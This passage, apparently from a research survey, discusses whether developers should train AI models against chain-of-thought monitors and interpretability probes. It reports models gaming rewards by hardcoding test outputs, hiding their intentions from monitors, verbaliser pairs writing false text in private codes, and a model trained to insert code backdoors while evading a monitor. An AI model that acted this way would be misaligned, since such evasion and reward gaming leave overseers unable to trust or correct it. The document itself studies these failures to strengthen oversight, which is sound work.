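In these experiments, explanation training ran alongside the training that changed the behaviour. A repair often comes later, when the loss no longer ties explanations to behaviour. To test whether explanations stay faithful in that case, one could train a model to explain itself, retrain it to ignore hints without any explanation data, and then ask it the same questions again. Until someone runs that test, the result supports including old explanations in the repair training more than it supports trusting a model that learned to explain itself beforehand.

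The method also needs varied behaviour to learn from. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can get almost every explanation right by always predicting a refusal. Each model learned to answer one type of question about one type of cue, so the relevant cue was known in advance.

### Routing the answer through the chain of thought

Researchers have also tried to train models so that their answers depend more on their chain of thought. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) did this without grading what the model wrote. They kept the ordinary reward for a correct result and changed how training updates the weights.

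They tried four changes to training. The first prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update, so information from the prompt has to pass through the reasoning. The second leaves the calculation unchanged but stops training from strengthening that direct connection. The third, called CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute to the weight updates. The fourth disturbs the model's representation of the prompt and trains the model to work despite the disturbance. All four encourage reliance on the reasoning but do not guarantee it, because the finished model can still read the prompt when it answers.

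In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. All four changes made the hint appear in the reasoning much more often. To test whether these mentions affected the answer, the researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. As ordinary training went on, altering the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With three of the four changes, altering the reasoning had about as much effect as altering the prompt, or more.

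They also measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. These scores improved too, but they are less independent evidence because the new updates act on the same connections. The mentions and the altered hints are better evidence because neither was part of the reward.

In a second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned reward for passing visible tests. They learned to hardcode a table of the expected outputs, and their programs passed only about 32% of hidden tests. Three of the four changes made the table appear in the reasoning much more often, but the models still cheated. In the example Jia and colleagues print, the reasoning describes ordinary bugs and then includes the cheating program without calling it a cheat. A monitor could find the same table in the final answer, so the extra transparency is less useful here than for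 hints.

The strongest result comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. Training with CoT Gradient did not make the model follow the hints less often than ordinary training did. But when the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, such mentions became rarer over time.

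Training that improves one measure of faithfulness may not improve another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports experiments that optimised one measure and scored the results with several. Most of the measures test whether the answer changes when the written reasoning is altered, for instance by cutting it short or adding a mistake. Improvements on these did not consistently carry over to parametric faithfulness, which concerns the model's weights rather than the text it is given.

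### Making activations easier to decode

A second network, called a verbaliser, can also turn a model's activations into text. Researchers usually train it alongside a third network that reconstructs the activations from the text, and reward both when the reconstruction is accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows that individual claims in the text can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. In a released verbaliser for a 7-billion-parameter model, changing a specific claim noticeably affected the reconstruction in only about 2% of cases, although the test probably misses some. In artificial examples where the truth was known, pairs of networks developed private codes, in which the verbaliser wrote false text that the third network had learned to interpret.

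The paper's remedy, RECAP, trains the model being explained. Small classifiers read its activations during training and predict chosen facts, such as which of 64 words appeared in the recent text:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' prediction loss

The result was then checked with fresh probes, because the classifiers could have adapted to the model. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the fresh probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for these words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. In a version with 512 words, the classifiers' low loss was misleading, because they achieved it by nearly always predicting that a word was absent, and fresh probes could decode nothing. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this.

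The improvement carried over only partly to explanations in words. When a new verbaliser named a word from the text, it was right 44% to 46% of the time, compared with about 6% without RECAP. A fresh probe could identify most of the verbaliser's false claims. But for words that RECAP had not included, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model (AUC 0.66 compared with 0.70).

RECAP makes it easier to check explanations of what the model stores, but not explanations of why it acts. Replacing the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless the classifiers are kept in the loss or added back at intervals. A later repair that left out the classifiers could therefore make the activations hard to decode again.

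## The proposed rule against training on interpretability signals

RECAP and the probe penalties put some reading of a model's internals into the loss or the reward. Some AI safety researchers think developers should never do this, because they will need those readings to judge whether the finished model is safe.

### The argument for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

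Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). His rule is to train only on a model's output, never on the method that produced it or on what interpretability techniques reveal about that method. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), published two days earlier, gave narrower advice. It warned against strong pressure on the chains of thought of the most capable models, but left open that later research might find a safe way to apply it. Anthropic's stated practice in 2026 is closer to Mowshowitz's rule, since it covers activation monitors as well as chain-of-thought monitors.

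The argument has three premises:

- Every detector makes errors.
- Training against a detector finds those errors.
- A detector that developers have trained against no longer gives independent evidence about the model.

These premises show that developers lose evidence when they train on a detector. They support the conclusion that developers should never do it only if that evidence is always worth more than any improvement in the model. Yudkowsky's own wording is more cautious, since he accepts that part of the training pressure produces better thoughts.

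### When training finds a detector's errors

Nobody in this debate claims that current detectors are error-free. Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), allows an exception to the rule for a technique good enough to detect every bad thought, but considers such a technique unlikely. However, training can exploit a detector's errors only if they follow a pattern, because a model cannot learn which text will escape a detector that errs at random.

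Whether training finds the errors also depends on what other behaviour would earn the reward. Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that gradient descent generally takes the easiest route. The detector has to be very hard to evade if evasion is the only way for the model to do well, but if behaving properly earns about as much, evasion only has to be harder to learn than good behaviour. The probe experiments fit this account, since the model that could retract false claims improved, while most of the models that faced hard coding problems learned to cheat.

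What the detector can see also matters. In OpenAI's coding experiment, the monitor that supplied the penalty read the model's reasoning but not its code edits. OpenAI chose this set-up to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who argues that the set-up made concealment the easiest option, because the model could clean up its reasoning and keep cheating in the code. With a monitor that saw both, honest work might have been easier than concealment.

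An Anthropic experiment gives this suggestion some support. Researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, into code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the finished code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When the researchers used both kinds of monitor at once, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without alerting the monitor that read it. But they tested one model from early 2025, and a more capable one might evade both monitors.

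Kaufmann and colleagues try to predict such outcomes before training. They separate the reward for the output from the reward for the chain of thought and ask whether the two align, are unrelated, or conflict. The rewards conflict when, for example, cheating raises the output reward but mentioning the cheating lowers the chain-of-thought reward. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that the chain of thought would become harder to monitor only if the rewards conflicted, and in their experiments conflicting rewards did make it harder to monitor.

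### What the lost evidence is worth

If the premises justify banning training against internals, they seem to justify banning training against outputs too. People who rate a model's answers also make errors, and training can exploit those errors. The researcher John Wentworth accepts this conclusion. He criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, for producing bad behaviour that looks good. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, draws the opposite conclusion. All training optimises a substitute for what developers want, so he sees no reason in principle to allow it for behaviour and forbid it for internals. Internals might even show things that behaviour cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched.

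Bronson Schoen replied that the key is to keep a detector in reserve. Behaviour comes from reasoning, which comes from activations, so a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning and then the activations. After training on the activations, the developer has nothing further back to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. If a linear probe fails, a non-linear probe or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. He also doubts that developers would lose much at present, because he does not trust any existing lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in safety audits as experimental.

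*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* offers a way to weigh the loss against the gain:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

The next table applies this to MacDermott's test, which passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. It compares holding the test out with training on it, assuming training makes every model pass. The percentages in the last two rows are invented.

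| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In the loss, no improvement | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In the loss, some improvement | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| In the loss, large improvement | 60% | 1 | 60% |

Training on the test therefore gives the better final model only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. But holding the test out is expensive. Only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the example of runs that cost $10 billion each. A developer who could afford only one run, and would deploy the result whatever the test showed, would do better with a model that has a 30% chance of being aligned than with one that has a 10% chance.

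### Rewards that cannot change beliefs

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He defends training on interpretability signals for a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain. He argues that the brain's reward depends on a reading of its own beliefs, because people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Yet compassion does not generally fade with age, as he points out in a reply to Benson's *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026).

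He attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires separately and updating them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail. Reward changes the desires, which he pictures as a weighted sum that scores each thought or plan. Reward therefore cannot directly distort the beliefs it depends on. Language models do not separate beliefs from desires in this way.

One reader suggested imitating it with gradient routing, which restricts a training signal to chosen weights. The reward would update only the weights responsible for desires. The reader noted that it is unclear whether language models have such weights, or could be given them without performing worse.

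Another reader thought the brain's signal might be robust simply because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for so much else. Byrnes replied that usefulness would keep the picture accurate but not connected to the reward. Similarly, a model can still represent deception after its probe has stopped detecting it.

### Keeping the probe out of the gradient

Byrnes later qualified his claim. Suppose a system already has two ways to deceive someone, and only one triggers the deception probe. Training its beliefs does not favour the undetected plan, and would not create it if it did not exist. But if the system happens to carry out that plan, the reward makes it more likely to do so again.

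The same objection applies to language models. Even when a probe is kept out of the gradient, the model is still under pressure to write text that the probe does not flag. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor was also outside the gradient, and the model it monitored still learned to hide its intentions.

Undetected cheating can also be rare at first. If it occurs in one attempt in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that it occurs at least once in 30,000 attempts. Training can then reinforce it if it receives a higher reward than the model's other attempts. Large training runs involve far more than 30,000 attempts, so a small experiment in which nothing went wrong is weak evidence about them.

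A commenter on Nanda's post guessed that this indirect pressure is worse, because what the model learns would also help it evade other detectors, whereas a gradient through one probe would mostly break that probe. Some evidence fits this guess. When Wong and colleagues penalised a model according to one judge's verdicts, three judges not used in training also became less accurate. When other researchers trained directly through a probe, new probes could still detect harmful behaviour. These experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question, but they suggest checking whether the model's activations have changed, which new probes can correct for, or whether its text has become less suspicious, which may affect every monitor that reads it.

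### Monitors that fail together

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. It would let developers train on some measures of alignment as long as they keep others, and anything similar to those others, out of training. Excluding similar measures is the harder part to apply, because two measures can look different and still miss the same faults.

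Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of faults. If they have identical blind spots, both miss 10%, so the second monitor adds nothing. In between, with a correlation r between their errors,

share missed by both = 1% + r × 9%

Suppose a developer trains against the first monitor until it finds no faults. If training removes every fault that monitor could detect and leaves the others unchanged, only the faults it misses remain. The second monitor's usefulness then depends on how many of those it catches.

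| Errors of the two monitors | Missed by both | Share of remaining faults the second monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% |

The second monitor would catch 90% of faults in all three cases if tested separately before training, so the developer cannot tell from its accuracy alone whether it will be a good held-out check. The developer could instead test both monitors on the same 1,000 known faults. The first would miss about 100, and of those, the second would miss about 10, 55 or all 100, depending on the case.

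This test is useful but incomplete, because training can produce kinds of faults that were not among the 1,000. Two monitors that made independent errors at first could both become worse as the model changes. A better experiment would train models against one monitor, reliably find the faults that remain, and measure how well the other monitors detect them. Wehner and Fritz did something similar with held-out toxicity probes, which stayed accurate. But all their probes were linear and read the same model, so the experiment did not test how well a different kind of tool would do.

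Chain-of-thought monitors are especially likely to fail together. If a model stops writing down its plan, no monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect the plan. Probes can be more varied, since developers can train them on different data, at different layers, or after the repair. Supporters of training on probes therefore argue that it preserves more of the ability to monitor the model than training on chains of thought does. That argument is weaker when the probe's score is part of the reward, because the model can also respond by changing its text.

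Nanda is more concerned about refreshing the probe during training than about training against a fixed probe, because developers can still train a new probe after using a fixed one. Repeatedly refreshing the probe penalises every easily readable representation of the fault, so it might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. In the experiment that refitted its probes after every update, fresh probes still worked well on text similar to their training examples. That result is reassuring, but it does not rule out the problem in longer training.

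### Choosing among trained models

A developer who uses a test only to accept or reject finished models also selects for models that pass it, including misaligned ones. MacDermott argues that this is still very different from training on the test. Suppose Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. She asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first person who can already do it probably speaks French. Bob instead puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so people who speak no French look up the translation. Training on a test is like Bob's method because it teaches models how to pass.

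Selection comes closer to training when it is repeated. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes a robot that removes angry people by measuring activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. If the robot does this throughout human evolution, people end up just as angry, but it can no longer read their anger. The people who remain really are less angry only if the robot does this once and evolution then stops. In machine learning, a developer who makes small changes to the models that passed and tests them again is repeating the selection. The new models inherit whatever let the old ones pass, so a second pass adds little evidence.

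Retraining from scratch until a model passes avoids that inheritance, but MacDermott's 50% figure assumes that each training idea has an independent 10% chance of working. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that the ideas come from the same community and face the same underlying difficulty, so if one fails, we should be less confident in the rest.

Suppose it is equally likely that every idea works 20% of the time or that none ever works. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only a 21% chance of being aligned, because so many failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. If a developer keeps trying until a model passes, that model has a 35% chance overall. The test is as accurate as before, but the developer has given misaligned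 models more opportunities to pass by luck, so anyone judging the final model needs to know how many were discarded. MacDermott agreed with a similar comment and said that selection helps only when some ideas work and others do not.

How developers respond to a failed test also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists alternatives to penalising whatever the monitor flags. Developers can fix the flaw that let the model cheat, leave the flagged attempts out of training, or train the model on a written statement of the principle it broke. These alternatives put less pressure on the monitor, but a developer who repeats them until the warnings stop is still selecting for models that don't trigger it. According to the same post, the right response to a model that schemes against its developers is probably not to deploy it.

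### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became a public dispute in February 2026, when Goodfire announced $150 million in new investment and a plan to use interpretability in training. Thomas McGrath, its chief scientist, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He wants to break down what a model would learn from each training example into labelled parts, then choose which parts it learns. In his example, a text solves maths problems in the style of a pirate, and the developer wants the model to learn only the maths. McGrath acknowledges that deleting the pirate part of the update fails, because the model learns it another way. He maintains that other algorithms avoid this by not working against gradient descent.

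Satya Benson asked on the forum LessWrong whether this was an example of the forbidden technique. One commenter replied that choosing parts would help only if developers could identify and understand all of them, because otherwise the pressure would move to the parts they had missed. A displaced fault arises in the same way when an engineer removes the red paint but overlooks the brass handles.

Other critics objected mainly because they expected Goodfire to sell these methods to the companies that build the most capable models, which are also the ones that most need interpretability as a held-out test. Schoen added that companies tend to adopt a useful method unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation. He thinks they should first have evidence that it doesn't.

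Nanda doubted such sales were likely, because Goodfire would have only about five possible customers of that kind, and each could develop the method itself for less than Goodfire would want to charge. He thought companies that adapt open models were a more natural market. He also expected that using internals would require difficult changes to the software that trains the largest models. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that adding a probe would be easier. One critic still could not see where else investors expected Goodfire's profits to come from.

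McGrath told critics that the leading AI companies were unlikely customers, and that he would endorse using these methods in their training runs only if the problem of training and testing with the same tools had a strong solution. He would not promise never to sell to them, partly because Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools. In March, on Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, he and his colleague Dan Balsam agreed that the methods were immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet.

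Goodfire has two technical answers to the criticism that using its interpretability tools in training makes them less reliable. One is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, which Goodfire says allows longer training without the model learning to evade the probes. But the lie-detector experiments showed that a frozen scorer can still reward text that it misclassifies.

The other answer is to train with one set of tools and test with another. McGrath points out that training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before deployment can be slow and thorough. He would train with simpler tools and reserve for testing activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model's internals. He describes the idea as hypothetical and acknowledges that most successful interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which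 limits how independent they can be. The hallucination experiment did not try this approach, since it reserved no other interpretability tool for testing.
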